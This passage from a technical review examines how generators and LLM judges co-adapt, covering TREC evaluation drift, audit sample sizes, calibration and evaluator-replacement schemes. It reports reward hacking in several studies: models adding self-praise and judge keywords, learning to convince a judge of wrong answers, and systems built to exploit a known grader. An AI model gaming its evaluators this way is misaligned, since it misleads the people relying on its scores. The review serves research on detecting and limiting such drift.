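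Before the change, the judge overrates every system by 0.10 but ranks them correctly. Adding the judge improves C enough by human standards to rank above B. But the judge's score for C rises by 0.20, almost three times the real gain, which puts C ahead of A even though people still prefer A. Tau drops from 1 to 1/3. C's developers were right to add the judge, but anyone who picks the top system on the judge's leaderboard now gets the second-best one.

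This can happen even if the judge doesn't change, in which case each team is exploiting a frozen evaluator. The adaptation becomes mutual only across the field, if researchers choose and revise judges by how well they agree with current systems, and developers build those judges into the next systems.

#### Validation that expires

Dietz argues that a validation result covers only the data, human judgements and class of systems used to produce it. Researchers often want to apply it more widely. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), for instance, provides a judge for systems that help readers assess whether news is trustworthy. Its developers validated the judge on submitted runs and released it so that others could score future systems without new assessors. This works only if the judge scores future systems the same way it scored those runs.

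Dietz expects that, even without circular grading, judges will reach the kind of limit the J-Zero researchers suspected in their frozen Judge and will no longer be able to tell the best systems apart. She presents this as a hypothesis to test.

### Grading systems with the judge they contain

Clarke and his team at the University of Waterloo designed one TREC 2024 run to exploit automatic grading. They pooled the top passages from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and had a model compare the best ones in pairs. The run ranked 5th by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by human grades. The team used a different prompt from UMBRELA's, so keeping the exact prompt secret would not have prevented this.

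Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team adopted the judge. They re-ordered each submitted system's results by UMBRELA's grades, which consistently improved the systems according to human grades. They then ranked the improved systems twice, once by human grades and once by the same UMBRELA grades used for the re-ordering. The table shows tau between the two rankings.

| Runs compared | Original systems | Systems re-ordered by the judge |
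|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Among the top five systems, the judge and the human assessors disagreed on which system ranked higher in seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by the judge's grades but 0.68 to 0.72 by the assessors' grades.

The clearest effect is the fall in agreement from 0.84 to 0.63 across the top 60. Agreement among the top 20 was already poor and fell only a little further. The negative value comes from five systems and 27 queries, which are too few for it to mean much. The simulation also changes more than the judge's bias, because sorting every system's results by the same grades makes the systems more alike and so harder for any evaluator to tell apart. It is also an extreme case, in which every team has exactly the grades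 that will decide its score.

#### What developers gain from knowing the test

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a system can gain from different kinds of knowledge about its evaluator. They used 19 report requests from TREC 2024, based on a collection of ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. Assessors had written a list of *nuggets* for each request without help from a language model. Nuggets are questions with answers that a good report should cover. Auto-ARGUE, an automatic grader running on Llama 3.3 70B, checked which nuggets each report covered and whether its citations supported its sentences.

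The researchers built a system called Crucible, which guesses likely nuggets and writes a report around them, using the same Llama model. They gave it two kinds of inside knowledge, the grader's prompts and the assessors' nuggets. With the prompts, Crucible could run the grader's checks and discard any sentence that failed. Filtering by the citation check raised the citation score by 18% to 20%. With the assessors' nuggets instead of its own guesses, Crucible covered 44% to 59% more of them. With both, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

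The experiment shows how far the scores can rise, but not how much of the rise is undeserved, because people didn't grade the reports systematically. The researchers compared two reports on one topic and couldn't agree which contained more relevant facts. One researcher found the filtered report's citations more faithful, so the filter may well bring some real improvement.

Later runs at TREC 2025 offer a rough comparison with human grading. When Auto-ARGUE graded the runs, the citation filter raised the score from 0.83 to 0.99, and the team's approaches all ended up between 0.97 and 0.99. In a separate task, people checked the citations, and scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks and measures differ, but the human checkers could distinguish approaches that Auto-ARGUE scored almost the same.

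#### A smaller effect in ordinary systems

Most developers don't design their systems to exploit a grader. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) looked for bias among ordinary TREC runs from 2023. They used 82 queries, 51 written by people and the rest by language models. Both human assessors and GPT-4 graded relevance. The researchers then used a statistical model to separate the effect of the judge from the effects of the query and the type of system.

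GPT-4's grades raised nDCG by about 0.21. The extra benefit for systems built on GPT models was only 0.018, which could easily be chance. On mean average precision, the extra benefit was 0.032 and statistically significant, but systems that combined GPT with another language model, T5, lost 0.027. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the bias matters more for absolute scores than for comparisons between systems. This fits the general finding that judges favour related models, and it suggests that using a model from the judge's family does much less damage than using the judge's own grades.

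### Which parts have people measured?

| Part of the spiral | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Judges rank existing systems much as people do | Measured, though agreement is weaker among the best systems |
| A judge inside a system can bring real gains | Measured with human grades |
| Systems that contain judges become the norm | Predicted from examples, without a count |
| Rankings fail when systems contain the judge's signal | Measured in a simulation and in runs designed to exploit it |
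| Rankings fail for ordinary systems, and worse systems spread | Predicted |

The following year's competition comes closest to testing the last prediction. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports 46 retrieval runs from 12 groups, which assessors graded on 22 queries. The organisers class the three best runs as systems that generate text as part of retrieval. The judges' ranking still agreed well with the human one. Both rankings had the same two runs in first and second place and the same ten runs in the top ten, but they ordered 11 of the 45 pairs among those ten differently.

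This counts against a rapid breakdown, but the organisers had also replaced the judge, GPT-4o, with a group of newer models and given them the same lists of subtopics that the assessors used. The result therefore shows that an updated judge can still agree with the assessors a year later, but it doesn't show that the 2024 validation still held. For written answers, agreement was weakest when models performed every step of the grading.

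Farzi and colleagues found lower figures for answers from the same competition. With UMBRELA's prompt, two open models from 2024 reached tau values of 0.49 and 0.51. These judges graded whole answers instead of passages and used different language models, so the results don't show a fall from 0.89. A proper test of drift would apply one unchanged judge to several years of systems, with fresh human grades each year and a record of which systems contain a judge.

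Farzi and colleagues' results also point to a problem with the reference ranking. On two tasks that people had graded, the judge based on Qwen 2.5 agreed with the official ranking more closely than the one based on Llama 3.1. On a third task the Llama judge agreed more closely, but the official scores came from Auto-ARGUE, which runs on a Llama model. The differences are small. But when a field uses a judge's scores as the official result, a new judge can look accurate because it resembles the old one.

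### Can developers build human judgement into a system too?

Dietz argues that developers can build anything an evaluator uses into their own systems, including safeguards such as a panel of judges, varied prompts or hidden labels. She thinks human judgement can't become a reusable component in this way. The University of New Hampshire's companion article, *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, calls this "an operational fact about where the signal lives".

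Models already learn from human labels. Reward models are meant to turn human judgement into a reusable component, and search engines have long trained on relevance grades from people. Human authorship doesn't protect a test once developers, or the models they use, have seen the answers. In *Insider Knowledge*, people wrote every nugget in the test, and a system that had the nuggets could still score almost perfectly.

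New human judgements of current output still protect against this drift. A system can run the same judge that will grade it, with the same model and prompt, and so reproduce that judge's mistakes almost exactly. But it can only predict what a person will think of an answer that nobody has read yet. If it predicts well, people like its answers, which is usually what its developers wanted. Hidden labels give some of the same protection, since a system can guess at them but not copy them, and Dietz and colleagues themselves recommend blind testing.

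New human judgements also have weaknesses. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment showed that a system can exploit what assessors in a hurry tend to miss, even when those assessors are not part of the system.

Assessors may also lean towards the judge if they see its grades. At TREC 2024, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues had assessors on some queries start from UMBRELA's grades and correct them. The average tau for a single query was 0.72 on those queries and 0.55 on queries where assessors worked independently. The two sets of queries were different, so the judge's influence may not explain the whole gap. In 2025, GPT-4.1 drafted the lists of subtopics that assessors used for grading, and people reviewed and edited them. Dietz wants test material that a model can't regenerate by itself, but accepts that people are finding such material harder to write.

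## How can the drift be measured and held back?

New human judgements of current output cost money, so developers have good reason to look for a cheaper warning of drift. The loop already produces the rate at which generator and evaluator agree at no extra cost, but that rate can rise while the model gets much worse.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B three times with different random seeds, using a majority vote as the reward. All three runs ended in endless repetition. In one of them, a developer who watched only the vote would have thought the run was healthy. Between the update that damaged the model and the one that completed its collapse, the winning answer's average share of the vote on training problems rose from 78% to 86%, and the winning answer was correct 85.1% of the time, up from 77.9%. Over the same period, the share of test answers that hit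 the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

Training in these loops rewards the generator for agreeing with the evaluator, so a working loop and a drifting one both produce high agreement.

### What to track in each round

No single measure is enough, because each one misses something.

| Measure | Warning sign | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's score | It rises while the other measures stand still | Whether the rise is real |
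| Blind human ratings of current outputs | They fall or level off while the evaluator's score climbs | Faults that raters overlook |
| Outside test, such as unseen tests for programs | It falls behind the evaluator's score | Anything the test doesn't cover |
| KL divergence from the original model | It jumps suddenly | Whether the change is for the better |
| Variety among answers to the same prompt | It falls steadily | Whether the lost answers were any good |

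Ratings are blind when the raters don't know which round an answer comes from. Shuffling some first-round answers into every later batch helps show whether the raters' own standard has changed. If they mark those answers lower than they did at first, their standard has risen.

A judge that runs on another company's servers can change without notice, so a falling score might mean a worse generator or a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) distinguishes the two by having the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of items that people labelled in advance. The items and labels never change, so only a change in the judge can shift the result. In 60 runs where the judge was silently switched from one Gemini model to another, the method attributed the change to the judge every time.

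The fixed set can't show whether the judge is right about new outputs. Jiapeng Li's *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared the verdicts of frozen judges with test results for 35 public coding-agent submissions on 250 real software problems. The judges accepted more of the failing programs when a more capable agent had written them. Re-scoring old programs could not have revealed this, because the judges had not changed.

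Correcting a judge's scores with its old error rates can increase the error. Suppose a judge passes 90% of an old version's correct programs and 50% of its faulty ones. The old and new versions both solve 60% of the tasks, but the new version's faulty programs look better, so the judge passes 60% of them. Its overall pass rate rises from 74% to 78%, a false gain of 4 points. The standard correction subtracts the old rate of false passes and divides by the difference between the two old pass rates, which gives (78 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 70%, a false gain of 10 points. In Jiapeng Li's data, this kind of correction raised the average error in comparing versions from 3.8 points to 19.5. People therefore have to label current outputs. Supplementing a sample of 80 labelled tasks with the judge's verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

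### How large an audit has to be

Suppose that in each round people compare 500 fresh pairs of answers, and the judge picks the same answer as the person in 80% of them. The standard error, which is the typical error due to the luck of the draw, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 1.8 percentage points

Each round's measurement has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the difference between two rounds has a standard error of √2 × 1.8, or 2.5 points. If nothing has changed, the measured difference will exceed about 5 points (1.96 × 2.5) 5% of the time. A fall from 80% to 77% is therefore weak evidence of drift, while a fall to 74% is hard to explain by chance.

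However, the audit will miss a real 5-point drop in agreement about half the time, because the measured drop will fall below the threshold. The real drop has to be about 7 points for the audit to catch it four times out of five. Lowering the threshold to 2 points would take about 3,100 pairs per round.

Slow drift is harder to detect. If agreement falls by one point per round, comparing neighbouring rounds will rarely reveal the decline, even though it reaches 10 points after ten rounds. The developer should therefore also compare each round with the first. A larger first sample makes it possible to detect smaller drops. With 2,000 pairs in the first round and 500 in each later one, the detection threshold falls from 5 points to 3.9, and the developer pays for the extra labels only once.

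Frequent checking creates false alarms. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Splitting the 5% among the ten tests solves this but raises the alarm threshold for 500 pairs to about 7 points. Yitao Li tested the common practice of running a 5% test on recent data after every new observation, and it raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

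The alternative that Yitao Li uses works like a running bet against the claim that nothing has changed. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it on each new label. If the claim is true, no betting scheme makes money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check the result after every label without causing extra false alarms.

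### Measuring what happens when nothing changes

These calculations cover only random sampling error. Other measurement errors can be larger, and they can be found by running the whole audit on a model that has not changed. The differences that appear are the *measured null*, the amount of change an audit reports when there is none.

While auditing three rounds of self-training, Xu and colleagues sent a frozen copy of the model through the same evaluation as the trained ones and counted the problems that each model gained and lost. With one attempt per problem and random sampling switched off, the frozen copy seemed to lose 9 of 200 problems and gain 6. Most of these changes came from servers processing many requests together. Sending the same requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. When the researchers instead estimated each problem's success rate from 128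 attempts, the frozen copy lost one problem and gained none.

A popular measure of new ability fared worse. It counts problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once afterwards. By this measure, the frozen copy gained 7 of 25 previously unsolved problems without any training, solving each only once, by luck. Requiring two successes reduced the figure to zero in that comparison, but the rate across all 110 comparisons between untrained runs was still 5.8%. Four untrained runs were too few to estimate this baseline rate precisely, since the result ranged from 2.2% to 9.8% depending on which four the researchers used.

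The same control can show that damage is real. On a set of 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, a model trained on its own correct solutions failed 106 that it had solved before training, while a frozen copy typically seemed to lose 8. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in that run, so the average alone would have hidden the losses. All of these results come from one family of models on mathematics.

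An audit of a judge needs a baseline for how much the judge's agreement with human raters varies when the generator hasn't changed. The simplest way to get one is to draw two batches of answers from the same generator, send both to the same judge and pool of raters, and compare the agreement. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a related method for a product with many users. It split the users at random into two halves 4,000 times and used half of those splits to set alarm thresholds for seven measures. On the other splits, the seven measures together raised a false alarm 4.5% of the time. The checks also showed that the evaluators had received only about 6% of the text of a typical long report. When they received all of it, the score for the same reports fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

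### Is the judge still right about the answers it now sees?

Agreement on pairs measures how often the judge is right. Many judges also attach a probability to each verdict, and training can use that probability as the reward. A judge is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often answers are correct. For example, when it gives answers an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% of them should be.

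In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured this throughout a training run. A judge with about 27 billion parameters, which did not see the correct answers, rewarded a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, for solving mathematics problems. Before training, the researchers adjusted the judge's probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then kept the judge unchanged. They also checked each of the 25,600 answers written during training against an answer key, but these checks did not affect the reward.

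They sorted the answers into ten groups by the judge's probability and averaged the gap between that probability and the true share of correct answers. The average gap was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same underlying model but read in the ordinary way from its next-word probabilities. The better-calibrated judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps, so there was no sign that the generator had learned to get high rewards for wrong answers. Test accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost exactly the same gain as when the answer key was used for the reward.

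The calibration failed on harder problems. When the researchers trained only on problems the small model mostly got wrong, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Correct answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much weaker signal than the answer key's 1 and 0. The generator still improved, though probably less than it would have with the key. The researchers suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard answers, but they had not yet tried this for these problems. A hundred new labels cut the average gap on programming from 0.142 to 0.090.

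Even when the gap is small, the audit has to check whether correct answers score higher than wrong ones, because a judge that gave every answer to those hard problems a 17% chance of being correct would be perfectly calibrated but useless for training. The evidence comes from one run of each kind, on mathematics, and the judge was a product of the researchers' own company. Since the judge never changed, the experiment tests only whether a frozen evaluator stays reliable as the generator changes. An evaluator that learns would need the same check after every update.

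### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Audits find drift after it has happened, but *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses an audit to decide when the evaluator may change. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do, and the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement.

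In the main experiment on scientific papers, GPT-5.5 powered both a writer and a reviewer, and its weights stayed fixed. Another agent edited the instructions and code around the model, building a growing archive of versions and further editing the promising ones. The method has five parts.

1. During one stretch of the search, called an *epoch*, a single frozen reviewer scores all the writers.
2. New versions of the reviewer meanwhile take a test on a fixed set of human-written papers with known accept or reject decisions.
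3. At the end of the epoch, a new reviewer replaces the old one only if it scores higher on that set. The comparison uses a cautious estimate that penalises small samples. Five correct verdicts out of five count as 0.61, while 45 out of 50 count as about 0.8.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. It scores old writers again only if the search returns to them.
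5. Machine-written papers that the old reviewer accepted become test material. Later reviewers earn a quarter of their score by rejecting them, and the other three quarters by judging human papers correctly.

Erasing the scores matters because marks from a lenient reviewer and a strict one aren't comparable. When the researchers kept the old scores, the ranking of writers hardly changed after a replacement, and replacements eventually stopped. In a version that used a smaller model and made no replacements, the writer eventually had all 75 of its papers accepted.

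The table compares two reviewers on 100 human-written papers, half of which had been accepted, and on machine-written papers. The first reviewer comes from a search whose evaluator never changed.

| | Fixed-evaluator search | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers accepted | 45% | 32% |
| Papers accepted from the fixed search's writer | 64% | 10% |
| Papers accepted from the Red Queen writers | 81% and 86% | 29% and 31% |
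| Correct decisions on human papers | 88% | 80% |

The first reviewer accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate at which it accepted human ones. Iacob and colleagues describe the second reviewer as equally strict on machine-written and human papers. That holds for papers by the Red Queen writers, which evolved in the same search, but the reviewer accepted the other writer's papers at less than a third of the rate for human papers. The Red Queen writers may be better, but they may also have learned to produce what this kind of reviewer accepts, which would be co-adaptation.

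No human expert reviewed the generated papers, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Equal acceptance rates are the right target only if the machine-written papers are about as good as the human ones. The reviewers also earned credit for rejecting every paper in the pool, including any that deserved acceptance. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from the new writer and 21.8% from the old one with a similar amount of search, but all four ran on GPT-5.5, the same model that wrote the papers.

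The programming results have an outside check, because tests decide whether the code works. In a search with GPT-6 Astra, the new method's best coder passed 82.1% of 28 held-out tasks, against 75.0% for the fixed-evaluator search, a difference of two tasks. The evolving reviewers' verdicts may explain less of this gain than improvements to the code that the coder and reviewer shared. Nearly every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of both failing and passing programs, and the winning coder appeared before the last reviewer took over.

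#### What the error bound guarantees

Let Q(e) be evaluator e's true score on the fixed labelled set, and suppose each estimate of Q is off by at most η. The new evaluator has the highest estimate, so

Q(new) ≥ estimate(new) − η ≥ estimate(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η

If the estimates are accurate to within 3 points, one replacement can lower the score by at most 6 points. If the system compares candidates by their exact scores on the whole set, the estimation error η is zero and each replacement must raise the score by at least one item. A set of 100 equally weighted items therefore allows at most 100 replacements.

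The bound covers only the score on that set, and if developers use the set repeatedly, its scores can stop reflecting accuracy on other papers. Suppose 20 reviewers all have a true accuracy of 80%. On a set of 100 papers, their scores will vary by chance with a standard error of 4 points, and the best score will be about 87% on average. A developer who adopts the top scorer will record a 7-point improvement that doesn't exist. A search that tries hundreds of versions is even more likely to find one that happens to suit these papers.

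The usual protection is a second labelled set that is not used in the selection. Iacob and colleagues kept one and used it to measure the accuracies of 88% and 80%. Once a developer acts on results from the second set, it also gradually becomes less reliable and needs replacing. A set of human-written papers also doesn't test how evaluators judge machine-written ones, so they added the accepted papers as tests. They acknowledge that weak or biased labels would let evaluators drift, and that even good labels limit evaluators to the judgement already in them.

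*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses far fewer labels. Its evaluator combines small, readable detectors, each of which looks for one kind of flaw. The search for a good combination uses only ten reference items and the detectors' agreement on unlabelled outputs. The researchers audit the evaluator on a separate labelled set that the search never uses. When they removed the safeguards based on reference items, the evaluator degenerated into a detector that no longer measured anything useful.

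With this evolving evaluator, agents in programming, database queries and report writing improved 88% to 110% as much as they did with correct answers or the best available rubric. In report writing, the agents still learned to game the criteria. A separate judge revealed this, and adding one detector fixed it. With ten items, one changed verdict moves agreement by 10 points, so such a small set can stop an evaluator from becoming meaningless but can't detect gradual drift. Readable detectors partly compensate, because a person can inspect them to see what the evaluator rewards.

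### Restraints during training

#### Checks that a program can run

When a program checks part of an answer, self-praise can't raise the score for that part. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a computer will respond to an action, such as what a terminal prints after a command. A language model scored the predictions on five criteria, and the predicting model learned to add self-praise, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions.

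The Qwen team took three measures against this. For some of the data, a program checked the prediction and gave it full marks or none. The team then combined the judge's score with this result at a ratio of nine to one. The judge's instructions also required an exact match wherever the correct output was predictable, so praise there did not raise the score. Finally, the team removed the generator's reasoning before passing the prediction to the judge.

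A check that counts for one part in ten constrains the score only weakly. If the ratio sets the weights of two scores on the same 25-point scale, failing the check loses 2.5 points, while self-praise that raises the judge's score by 3 points adds 2.7. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a stricter combination on their hard problems. A correct answer scored 1, and a wrong one scored at most 0.5, depending on how far the judge estimated the reasoning got before its first error. A wrong answer could therefore never outscore a correct one. Accuracy reached 75.7%, compared with 75.3% for the answer key alone, so the judge's partial credit did no visible harm but may not have helped either.

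Someone has to write and maintain these checks, and many tasks allow only partial ones. A check misses whatever it doesn't test, so a program can pass and still be unreadable. A generator can also learn to satisfy a weak check, as the model did when Wen and colleagues rewarded it for passing two simple tests.

#### KL penalties

A KL penalty needs no labels and costs little more than running the reference model. Its real price is that it holds back good changes as firmly as bad ones. It is also weak against a small habit that the evaluator greatly overrates. Suppose the original model ends 10% of its answers with a line of self-praise, and training raises that to 90% while changing nothing else. The KL divergence is

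0.9 · log(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 · log(0.1 / 0.9) = 1.76

With a penalty weight of 0.001, this reduces the reward by less than 0.002, so any larger bonus from the judge gives the habit a net gain. A weight large enough to stop the habit would also stop most useful learning. The penalty works better against large, sudden changes, although a small penalty failed to prevent collapse under majority voting.

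#### Evaluators from unrelated models

A judge from another model family can show whether an improvement depends on one judge's scoring habits. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a loop in which Gemini 3 Flash graded reviews written by an agent, and another model used the failed criteria to revise the agent's instructions. When GPT-5.4 mini graded newly written reviews, the average score still rose from 0.58 to 0.74, so the gain was probably not specific to Gemini's grading. But both graders used the same criteria, so a fault in the criteria would have affected both sets of scores.

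A second judge requires another set of model calls and its own check against human labels. It stops being independent once developers train on its verdicts or use them to select models. Even a judge from another model family that hasn't been used in these ways will miss errors that both families make and preferences that language models share but people don't.

Changing the judging procedure can sometimes help more than changing the judge model. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that a small judge, Qwen3-4B, accepted 71.9% of wrong answers after a generator had trained to convince it. When the same judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could still see the generator's answer. The judge has to write some extra text for each verdict. The procedure worked because the judge could solve the problems, and got 97% of them right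 when it answered first. If it had made the same mistake as the generator, it would have accepted the wrong answer with more confidence than before. The procedure also doesn't directly apply to essays, which have no single answer for the judge to write down first.

### How far to trust the human labels

All these methods eventually rely on labels from people, and people make mistakes. If a rater picks the better answer with probability h and the judge does so with probability j, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

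h·j + (1 − h)(1 − j)

A change in j therefore changes agreement by only 2h − 1 times as much. If two equally reliable raters agree on 75% of pairs, each has an h of about 85%, and the factor is 0.71. In the audit with 500 pairs, a measured fall of 5 points in agreement would then mean that the judge's accuracy had fallen by about 7 points.

Collecting several ratings per pair reduces this noise, but rating more pairs usually helps more. With the same raters, 1,500 ratings can reveal a change in the judge's accuracy as small as about 4.0 points if each rating covers a different pair, compared with about 4.6 points if three people rate each of 500 pairs and the majority decides.

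Some disagreement between raters reflects real differences in preference. If 60% of readers want short answers and 40% want long ones, a majority label will always favour the short answer. A judge that learns this rule will match every label but disagree with 40% of readers. The audit should keep the individual ratings and report how they split, because each round of the loop may improve results for the majority while making them worse for everyone else.

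The most serious errors are those that raters share with the judge. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training made the generator's faulty programs more convincing to people. Larger samples or more raters of the same kind would not have corrected that. Shared errors can even raise agreement. Suppose the judge and the raters agree on 80% of ordinary pairs, but on 95% of pairs that contain a wrong but persuasive answer, because it fools both. If such pairs grow from 5% to 30% of the sample, the audit would show an improvement in agreement from about 81% to 84.5%.

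Developers can check whether human ratings are drifting too by giving raters the latest generator's answers to tasks with a known solution, such as programs with unseen tests, and recording how often they approve wrong ones. If that rate rises from round to round, the ratings are drifting, and the raters need more time, better tools or more expertise. The answers have to come from the latest generator because older mistakes may be easier to spot. Essays and advice have no known solution, so the best available check is to have experts examine a small sample at length and compare their verdicts with those of the ordinary raters.
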